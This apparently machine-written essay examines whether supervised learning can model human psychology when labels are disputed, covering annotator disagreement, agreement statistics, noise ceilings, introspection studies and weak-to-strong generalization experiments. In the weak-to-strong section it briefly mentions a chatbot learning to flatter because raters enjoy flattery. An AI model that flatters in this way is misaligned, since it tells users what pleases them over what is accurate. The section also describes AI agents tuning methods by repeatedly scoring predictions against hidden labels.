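# Can Machine Learning Model What Humans Disagree About or Do Not Understand? The Case of Human Psychology

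## What it means for the truth to be unclear, and what a model of a mind could be

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called a model, learns to predict answers from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label, the answer the model should give. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. Developers keep some examples back, and the model's score on this held-out data shows whether it has learned something that applies to new cases or has only memorised the old ones. Researchers now use the same method in human psychology to predict what people will choose, how they will judge a remark, or whether someone is ill. These labels are often in doubt because people disagree about the right answer, give a different one a week later, or have no way of finding it out.

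Machine-learning researchers call the answers they train and test on "ground truth", a term from remote sensing, where it meant measurements made at ground level. Labels come from instruments, experts, paid crowds and sometimes simulations. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) argues that every ground truth is a human construction, and shows how much depends on choices made along the way. One popular dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. It originally had a third group, of unknown edibility, which was merged with the poisonous group, and nobody can now tell from the data which mushrooms those were. In another of the paper's cases, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. When they sorted the same pixels into five broader types and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 92%. Labels aren't arbitrary, since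 a mushroom either is poisonous or isn't, but an accuracy figure always measures agreement with a set of labels that people constructed.

### Three kinds of unclear truth

Suppose a researcher offers someone a choice between $30 for certain and a coin flip for $70, and records which she takes. Nobody disputes the label, because it records an event rather than an opinion. But the explanation is missing, since theorists disagree about why people choose as they do, and she may not know herself.

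Labels for whether an online comment is hostile are judgement labels, because they consist of people's opinions. The people who supply them, called annotators, disagree with one another. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral reached an agreement of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

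Depression is a harder case because it is a construct, a psychological quantity that nobody can observe directly. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients can both qualify while sharing only one. Two clinicians might agree perfectly about who meets the criteria without knowing whether the criteria identify one illness, several illnesses, or the far end of a scale that includes everyone. Examining the patients again won't settle this question, which is one of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after.

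### Why two people label the same remark differently

Disagreement over a judgement label has several possible causes, and they call for different treatment. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from a model that survey researchers have used for decades, in which an observed answer equals a true value plus an error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. For labels they split the error up. The label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on

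$$\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\quad \beta_j,\quad \rho_i,\quad \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the item, $\delta_{ij}$ is this annotator's own settled view of it, $\beta_j$ is the item's ambiguity or difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's standing tendency across items, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip.

Their examples use possibly offensive remarks, each of which two annotators label twice. One annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, and the other calls it inoffensive both times. Each stands by the verdict on review, so they really do disagree. Both annotators change their answers on "Oh, that's just perfect" because without context the remark could be sincere or sarcastic. One annotator calls "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive once by mistake, then takes it back. Both think sarcasm is offensive, but one keeps failing to notice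 it in "Whatever you say, boss", so she is consistently wrong by her own standard.

One round of labelling is not enough to tell these apart, since each can appear as two people giving different answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns of circular reasoning in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine. Chew and colleagues run into a version of this problem. They applied their model to 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and found that ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But they had identified the ambiguous pairs partly from the pattern of the annotations, so some of that effect comes from how they chose the pairs.

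Over 30% of the examples in two datasets where people compared or rated the answers of AI systems contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases, according to figures cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Some of the rest follows people's attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), politically conservative raters gave higher offensiveness ratings to posts in African American English. Recruiting more raters would not remove such a difference, and the average rating would depend on who took part. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, concluding that sometimes there is no ground truth, because reasonable people who fully understand the question hold different opinions.

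The opposite case, in which annotators agree but are all wrong, gets less attention. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) stresses this shared error, which can arise when annotators misread the concept in the same way or bring the same bad assumption to it. Averaging removes individual slips, because they go in different directions, but it doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If every annotator takes a sarcastic remark literally, a hundred labels are no better than one, even though the agreement statistics will look excellent.

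### Agreement, reliability and the noise ceiling

When two people label the same comments, the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches they would get by chance.

| | B: hostile | B: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hostile** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: not hostile** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. If each had handed out labels at random, at the same rates as before, both would have said "hostile" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and "not hostile" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes the chance agreement $p_e$ 0.58. Then

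$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The correction matters most when one label is rare. If A and B each call ten of 100 comments hostile, with no overlap, they still agree on 80, but kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. (Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, handles more than two annotators; the 0.50 for hateful tweets is a Fleiss' kappa.) Kappa also falls when annotators have to make finer distinctions. In *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, kappa was 0.75 for whether a comment was offensive and 0.47 for how offensive it was.

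Test-retest reliability measures how closely a person's answers match when she is asked the same question again. On matters of taste, this is more informative than measuring whether people agree with each other. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses the example of favourite ice cream flavours, where nobody expects two people to agree but each person should be consistent. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences in true scores. If true viewing hours have a variance of 3 across people and slips of memory add a variance of 1, reliability is 3/4. Researchers on language data seldom measure test-retest reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported it, though many of those papers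 collected no labels.

Without repeated answers to the same question, it is hard to know how good a model could possibly be. If a person faces the same gamble ten times and takes the risky option seven times, a model that sees only the gamble should guess "risky" every time, and it will be right seven times. The noise ceiling is the best possible score on a dataset, given this kind of randomness. If people split 90 to 10 on half the gambles in a dataset and 60 to 40 on the other half, the ceiling for guessing single choices is 75%. A score of 74% may sound mediocre, but it is within one percentage point of that ceiling. The ceiling depends on what information the model has, and adding information about the person may make some of the apparent randomness predictable.

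Whether a model succeeds also depends on what it has to predict. If 620 people out of 1,000 take a gamble, the number in another 1,000 from the same population will be within a few percentage points of that. A model can therefore predict the population average very well while its prediction for each individual remains uncertain. The average can also hide disagreement. If half of a group rates a remark 1 for offensiveness and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3, a rating that nobody gave. A model that predicts the spread of answers would capture this split, but it still wouldn't show which half a particular person belongs to. The claim that a model "predicts human behaviour" could refer to the average, the spread or individual answers.

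### What people can report about their own minds

Asking people to explain themselves may not supply the missing truth about their minds. The classic evidence is from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. In a second experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the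 word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with everyday theories about what makes people do things, much as an onlooker would.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the interviewers in the stocking study asked about the wrong cause. Shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose each followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". With identical stockings, the rule selects the right-most pair, and "quality" is then a true account of how the shopper decided. They compare blaming position to telling a woman who chose the apartment she saw on Thursday that the day of the week had influenced her. The objection is a good one, although the rule is a conjecture, since nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used it, and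 the shoppers did end up believing something false about the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Better evidence now exists for at least one kind of decision. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that varied on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Around half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants were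 also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were doing more than inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

So people sometimes know why they made a choice and sometimes don't. This may not matter much for a model that predicts recorded outcomes. A table of positions and choices would have shown that shoppers favored the right-most stockings, whatever they said about them. Poor insight becomes a problem when researchers use people's explanations as labels. Reports of feelings are more trustworthy. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their own sensations and emotions better than observers do, and *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes that passage against followers of theirs who make more sweeping claims.

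### Predicting, measuring and explaining

A "model of a mind" can aim to predict behaviour, measure a construct, or explain the process that produces the behaviour. According to Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues in *The worst of both worlds*, the main difference between the two fields is that experimental psychologists mostly want to find causes, while researchers in supervised learning mostly want accurate predictions.

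The stockings show how far apart the aims can be. "People like things on the right" and "people keep the latest item unless it is worse" predict the same choices as long as everyone looks from left to right, and no quantity of further data from that table would separate them. Making shoppers start from the right would. A measure of how much each shopper cares about quality would be a different project again, and would need evidence of construct validity that neither rule supplies. (Whether very good prediction might itself amount to explanation is in dispute.)

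The argument that machine learning must break down where the truth is unclear usually runs together four claims.

1. Disagreement caps accuracy. If annotators match each other only 80% of the time, a model that learns from them cannot be right more than 80% of the time.
2. Models copy human errors. A model that learns from human judgements learns the mistakes along with the rest, and so can equal its teachers at best.
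3. Without human insight there is nothing to learn. If no one can say why people behave as they do, no one can put the reason into the training data.
4. Without checkable answers, training fails. A computer can verify a chess win or a mathematical proof, but it has no such test for whether a remark is hostile or whether depression is one illness.

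## Theory and simulations: whether human disagreement limits what a model can learn

When researchers who work with language data claim that human disagreement limits a model's accuracy, they usually mean that the model can't exceed inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two people give the same label to the same item. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea. They found six papers that stated it outright, including one that called agreement figures "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six cited a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

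The belief that human agreement limits model performance affects what researchers do. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes how the creators of a widely used word-similarity dataset collected new annotations because models had already reached the level of human agreement on older datasets. If agreement isn't a ceiling, researchers could have kept using the older datasets.

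### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Suppose that every comment in a collection is either hostile or not, and that two annotators each find the right answer 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They give the same label when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comments) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68%. A model that has worked out the right answer to every comment agrees with each annotator on 80%. That is 12 points above the supposed ceiling. The same thing happens at any accuracy $p$ between 50% and 100%, because

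$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (2p-1)(1-p) > 0$$

In this example, two people agree less often than a person and the model do, because both people make mistakes and the model makes none. The noise ceiling is therefore 80% rather than 68%, and it limits the model's measured score rather than its accuracy. A test that uses one annotator's labels as the answer key cannot show that the model is right every time.

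Richie and colleagues checked this with simulated annotators. Each item is a single number $x$ from a bell curve centred on zero, and an annotator labels it "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 50% at $x=0$ and 88% at $x=2$. Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the training labels and repeated the simulation 100 times. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its "yes" labels that are correct with the share of the "yes" items that it finds. The model's average F1 was 0.67 against the annotators' labels, compared with 0.58 between the two annotators. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators.

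To see where the advantage comes from, take an item that annotators label "yes" 70% of the time. Two annotators match on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always answers "yes" matches each of them 70% of the time. Notice that this simulation contains no right answers at all, only tendencies. The model wins by being consistent, and it doesn't need to know anything that the annotators don't. Since both annotators follow the same rule, they could equally be one person who labels the items on two occasions, so test-retest reliability isn't a ceiling either. (Real annotators do contradict themselves: *Consistency is Key* (2023) found inconsistent answers from the same people on four different language tasks.)

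Richie and colleagues then complicated the simulation by giving the two annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", making their answers more or less predictable, and letting them use a second variable hidden from the model. In some runs, the model also sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, as the annotators did. The model lost in eight of the 54 combinations. All eight included the hidden variable, and in seven the model also sampled its answers. The model won under conditions the researchers considered realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a hidden variable of modest importance.

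The researchers picked the settings to get both wins and losses, so the loss rate of eight out of 54 does not estimate how often models lose in practice. The hidden variable also never counted for more than half as much as the visible one. A person judging whether a remark is hostile may consider who said it, the tone and what provoked it, and a model that sees only the words could be missing most of what matters.

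Surprisingly, the model's lead in agreement scores widened when annotators used different thresholds. A strict annotator and a lenient one disagree about every comment that falls between their thresholds. A model trained on both learns a threshold in the middle, so its labels differ from each annotator's on only about half of those comments. If the strict annotator is right, the model mislabels about half of the contested comments, even though its agreement scores are higher than either annotator's.

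Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, in six papers, that also scored higher than human agreement. Their tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in recordings of trials, and spotting the errors of French speakers who stress the wrong syllable in German. Median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and median performance was 0.84. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for counterexamples, so their results don't show how common such systems are, and most of the other systems in the comparison fell well short of agreement. Some of the comparisons were also between an F1 score and a kappa, which is fair only when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is for marking phrases in a long text but not for deciding whether a witness is lying. The simulations avoid this problem by using the same measure for agreement and performance.

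Across all the systems, higher agreement tended to go with better performance (a rank correlation of 0.51), which may be why it seems plausible that agreement sets a ceiling on performance. *SemClinBr*, a paper on annotated Portuguese clinical notes, quotes a better description from Roberts and colleagues, who call agreement "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

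If a model can be more accurate than its test labels, it would be useful to know by how much. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that agreement alone puts limits on accuracy, given two assumptions. The limit for people comes from a short argument. For annotators $i$ and $j$,

$$P(\text{agree}) \;\ge\; P(\text{both right}) \;=\; P(i \text{ right} \mid j \text{ right})\,P(j \text{ right}) \;\ge\; P(i \text{ right})\,P(j \text{ right})$$

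The first step leaves out cases where both annotators are wrong in the same way. The last step assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items the other got right as on items in general. If the two are also equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement. In the earlier example, agreement was 68%, so the limit was 82%, and their true accuracy was 80%.

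For a group of $K$ annotators, Xu and colleagues average the agreement over all pairs before taking the root:

$$\text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree})}$$

This sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit loose when the group is small. Xu and colleagues leave those pairs out for most of their comparisons. This gives a tighter figure, but it is only an approximation, and the annotators' average accuracy can exceed it. For example, if one annotator is always right and another guesses between two options, they agree 50% of the time. The square root of that is 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%.

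The limit for the model runs in the other direction. Compare its answers with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. Where the combined label is right, a model that matches it is right too. Where the combined label is wrong, assume that the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Then

$$P(\text{model matches label}) \;\le\; P(\text{model right, label right}) + P(\text{model right, label wrong}) \;=\; P(\text{model right})$$

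so the model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the combined label. When this lower limit for the model is above the upper limit for the annotators, the model is better than the average annotator, and nobody has had to look up a single right answer.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions by having ten people name the most common colour or the most common shape in 100 computer-generated images of coloured shapes. The first assumption held. An annotator was right about the colour in 85.0% of the cases that another annotator got right, compared with 83.6% of cases overall. For shapes, the figures were 58.6% and 54.2%. The second assumption also held, though only narrowly for the weaker of two models on the shape task. That model was right in 58% of the cases where the annotators' combined label was wrong. However, the models had learned from other generated images and not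 from the annotators, so they had no opportunity to pick up the annotators' mistakes.

A model that learns from human labels can learn the labelers' mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 100 remarks are sarcastic, that everyone takes them literally, and that the model has learned to do the same. If it matches the majority label on 99 remarks, the bound would put its accuracy at 99% or more, when the true figure is about 80%. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct labels to check the assumptions, which is good advice where such labels exist.

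Xu and colleagues then applied the method to language tasks where the true labels are unknown. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best model, from 2020, matched the combined label on 91.9% of items, against an upper limit of 87.9% for the average annotator. They were more than 99.9% confident that the model was better than the average annotator. The best model was also ahead at sorting sentences into positive and negative, but with a confidence of only about 62%, and no model was ahead on a five-point scale of sentiment. These comparisons assume that each item has a true label. Where reasonable people differ, as Fleisig and colleagues think they sometimes do, there is no true label against which to bound accuracy.

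### Majority votes and shared error

Combining several people's labels is the usual remedy for individual mistakes. With five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time on a two-way question, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

With 25 such raters, the figure is above 99.9%. But if raters are more often wrong than right, their majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. When each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that percentage.

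The right answer needs more than half the vote to win only when a question has two possible answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a copy with random errors, and trained a small language model on sentences the experts generated. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. The wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right one could be the most common even with a small share of the vote.

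None of this works if the raters make the same mistakes. For example, on questions with two possible answers, all the raters might misread the same 10% of items but make independent mistakes on the rest, with each rater still right 80% of the time overall.

| | All errors independent | 10% of items misread by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of each rater** | 80% | 80% |
| **Agreement between two raters** | 68% | 82% |
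| **Accuracy of a majority of five** | 94% | 89% |
| **Limit with ever more raters** | 100% | 90% |

Shared error raises agreement from 68% to 82% but lowers the accuracy that raters can reach, however many there are. A researcher who had only the agreement figures would choose the labels in the right-hand column, which are worse. Shared error is therefore a more serious problem than disagreement for someone who wants the right answer.

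### Learning from labels that are partly wrong

A model can do much the same work as a vote even when each item has only one label, because it pools the labels of similar items. Among comments that look alike to the model, let $q$ be the share that are really hostile, and suppose annotators flip each label at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The share that carries the label "hostile" is then

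$$q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when $q$ is, so a model that picks the more common label gives the same answer as it would with clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the share of comments labeled hostile differs by 60 percentage points, instead of 100, between a group that is all hostile and a group that is all harmless. The model therefore needs more examples to tell the groups apart, but it can still do so with enough of them.

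The argument fails when the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can detect. Suppose annotators take 70% of sarcastic remarks literally. If the model can distinguish sarcastic remarks from others, it will learn to label them as literal too, and it will repeat this error more consistently as it gets more data.

Researchers who work with language data noticed long ago that agreement is a poor guide to which of these situations they are in. *SemClinBr* cites work by Reidsma and Carletta, who showed that learning algorithms can tolerate labels with low reliability and that a reliability of 0.8, which the field considers good, does not guarantee good performance.

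In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, which is a long list of numbers for each question. Some classifiers could use only part of the list. Their answers served as labels for a student classifier that could use the whole list, and so could reproduce every mistake in the labels. This student was hardly more accurate than the limited classifiers. Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The student that learned from these was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the answers of a limited classifier, the student removed the flips but kept the classifier's own mistakes.

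They also tested other patterns of error on ordinary language tasks, keeping the overall error rate the same. In one version they mislabeled the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, and the student began copying the errors much sooner than it did with a real teacher's labels. When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026), a theoretical paper, generalizes this point. In its model, the student learns only the part of a teacher's error that fits patterns the student can represent. Two teachers with equally large errors can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the same student, and even knowing how much their errors overlap isn't enough to determine how useful each one is. Weighting teachers by their raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. Finding the best weighting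 requires some clean labels, though possibly not many.

### A chess program that outplayed its teachers

A model can outperform its teachers, and chess provides a clear example. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. They limited the games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were given no board, rules or ratings, and were trained only to predict the next character of the game record. Against a standard chess engine, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

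They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move in proportion to its probability. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because it reproduces the average of all the players and an average can't exceed the maximum. At low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote. If 60% of players find the good move in some position and the others blunder in various ways, an imitator blunders 40% of the time at temperature 1 but almost never near 0. The measured gains came largely from a few positions like this. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more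 than five in some positions.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500-rated players fall short of 2000-rated players because of weaknesses they tend to share. In support of this, moves in common positions varied less in the dataset with stronger players. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and they add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

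Abreu and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with two more ways a model can surpass its sources. In one, the experts know different things, and the model does well if each expert writes mostly about what he knows. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues offer this as a way around misconceptions that non-experts share. It is less promising for human motives, because nearly everyone comments on them and, as the stocking shoppers showed, people tend to offer the same everyday theories.

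Besides removing errors, a model can combine facts from different experts. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required one fact from one expert and a second from another. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. So a model can produce correct answers that none of its sources had, though in this experiment all the necessary facts were in the training data.

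A chess program that plays at 1500 after learning from players rated below 1000 is a poor model of those players because it leaves out their blunders. A psychologist studying how weak players think needs those blunders, and so should leave the temperature at 1. The temperature should also stay at 1 in a model of people's opinions, because a majority answer hides disagreement just as an average does.

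### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ran their experiment on science questions as part of a larger project. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model as a stand-in for the people. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples for a much larger model. They measured how much of the gap between the two the student made up:

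$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the gap recovered is 0.5.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer. This task is the closest to psychology because its "correct" labels are human preferences.

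Students can do this because they have already learned a lot before training on their teachers' labels. GPT-4 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the labels mainly had to indicate which parts of its existing knowledge were relevant. Even so, students copied some of their teachers' errors. On the preference task, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivially easy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer, the average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

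Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze mathematically some of the conditions under which a student model outperforms its teacher. Both models fit straight-line relationships, so neither is stronger than the other. The student beats the teacher only when the number of teacher-labeled examples falls within a certain range. With too few, the student learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's mistakes. Those mistakes come from chance in the teacher's training, but they are fixed afterward, so more examples don't average them out.

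How much a student model can improve on its teacher depends on the setting. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple kind of neural network and find conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions in the same model, the improvement is smaller or absent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but when the teacher lacks a concept altogether, a student that imitates it discards information it could have learned.

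On tasks with checkable answers, practical methods have made training a model on a weaker teacher's labels almost as effective as training it on correct ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from a teacher's internal activity whether a given answer was correct, then kept only the answers it rated highest. In one case, the teacher was right on 43% of multiple-choice questions and the student began at 74%. Training on the teacher's unfiltered labels raised the student to 75%, while training on either the filtered labels or correct labels raised it to 81%. But the filtering network has to learn from questions with known answers. It carried over to other datasets in the same format, and did worse when the format of the task changed. For a disputed construct such as depression, researchers have no related dataset in which someone has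 marked the diagnoses as right or wrong.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports a 2026 experiment at Anthropic that recovered much more of the gap on chat preferences, where Burns and colleagues had done so badly. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels, so the labels still guided their search. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another of their methods failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods in Anthropic's production training, it improved performance by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from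 noise.

In nearly all of these experiments the teacher is a machine, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results look too good. A small model's errors may be unfamiliar to a large model and hard for it to reproduce. Human errors could be much easier to reproduce, because language models learn from human writing, where our misreadings and prejudices appear often. For example, a chatbot that learns to flatter because its raters enjoy flattery has reproduced a human error.

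## Annotation studies: how models score on items where people disagree

In theory, human agreement doesn't cap a model's accuracy. But simulated annotators have whatever habits a researcher gives them, so the claim also needs testing on panels of real people. One of the most informative tests comes from radiology rather than psychology. Its labels are still opinions, like labels for hostile comments, and unlike most annotation studies, it included extra experts who took no part in making the answer key.

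### Experts and models when a panel splits

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, begin with a coin toss. Suppose the answer key is the majority opinion of a panel, and three of its five members back the majority on some case. They assume that another expert with the same training would also pick the majority answer with probability 3/5, and that each case is a separate toss. If $p_d$ is the share of experts who back the majority label, then

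$$\text{expected accuracy} = p_d$$

On 100 cases with $p_d = 0.6$, an expert has about one chance in 60,000 of getting 80 or more right. With $p_d = 0.9$, the chance is 99%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets 50% right on average, so on three-to-two cases an expert scores on average only ten percentage points higher than someone who guesses.

They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. A panel of five radiologists had supplied the reference labels for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. Three other radiologists answered the same yes-or-no questions, as did four general-purpose AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini), which newer versions have since replaced. The three other radiologists averaged 0.95 accuracy where the panel was unanimous and 0.63 where it split three to two, close to what the coin toss predicts.

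| Finding | Panel | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3.0 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enlarged heart** | unanimous | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| | three to two | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| **Lung opacity** | unanimous | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| | three to two | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| **Support devices** | unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| | three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The gap between the models and the radiologists shrank most clearly on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Both models were 26 points behind when the panel was unanimous, but only five to seven points behind when it split. On enlarged hearts, though, GPT-5.1 was eight points behind on the unanimous X-rays and ten behind on the split ones.

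Elangovan and colleagues also report that models outscored the radiologists on some split cases, though in F1 rather than accuracy. On the 50 split X-rays for support devices, the four models averaged an F1 of 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72. But the panel's majority had answered "yes" on 58% of those X-rays, so a program that answered "yes" to all 50 would have scored 0.73. The models' higher F1 is therefore poor evidence that they detected anything the radiologists missed.

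Comparisons between models also depended on how much the doctors agreed. Gemini 2.5 looked better than its successor on X-rays the doctors disagreed on and worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, which seems right. They applied the same analysis to about 200,000 mammograms, but had no outside doctor for comparison and used the reference doctors' own labels as the human score. That guarantees doctors a perfect score wherever they agreed, so the X-rays are much better evidence.

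### Whether a split panel limits every classifier

Elangovan and colleagues conclude from the coin toss that where 60% of experts back the majority label, the expected accuracy of "any classifier", human or machine, is 60%. This doesn't follow, because a model can be more consistent than the experts, as the simulations by Richie and colleagues showed.

Suppose 60% of radiologists would answer A for a certain X-ray. A five-person panel then has a majority for A with probability 0.68, by the same calculation that gave 0.94 for five raters who are each right 80% of the time. A model that always answers A matches the panel 68% of the time, and a model that always answers B matches it 32% of the time. Another radiologist matches it 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 54% of the time. If the panel had 101 members, the model that always answers A would match it about 98% of the time, while the other radiologist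 would still match it just under 60% of the time.

These figures cover all panels, however they split. On the X-rays where the panel split three to two, the model that always answers A matches the majority 60% of the time, and another radiologist matches it 52% of the time. So if opinion in the whole profession is divided 60 to 40, the best possible score on those X-rays is 60%, and a radiologist should be expected to score lower.

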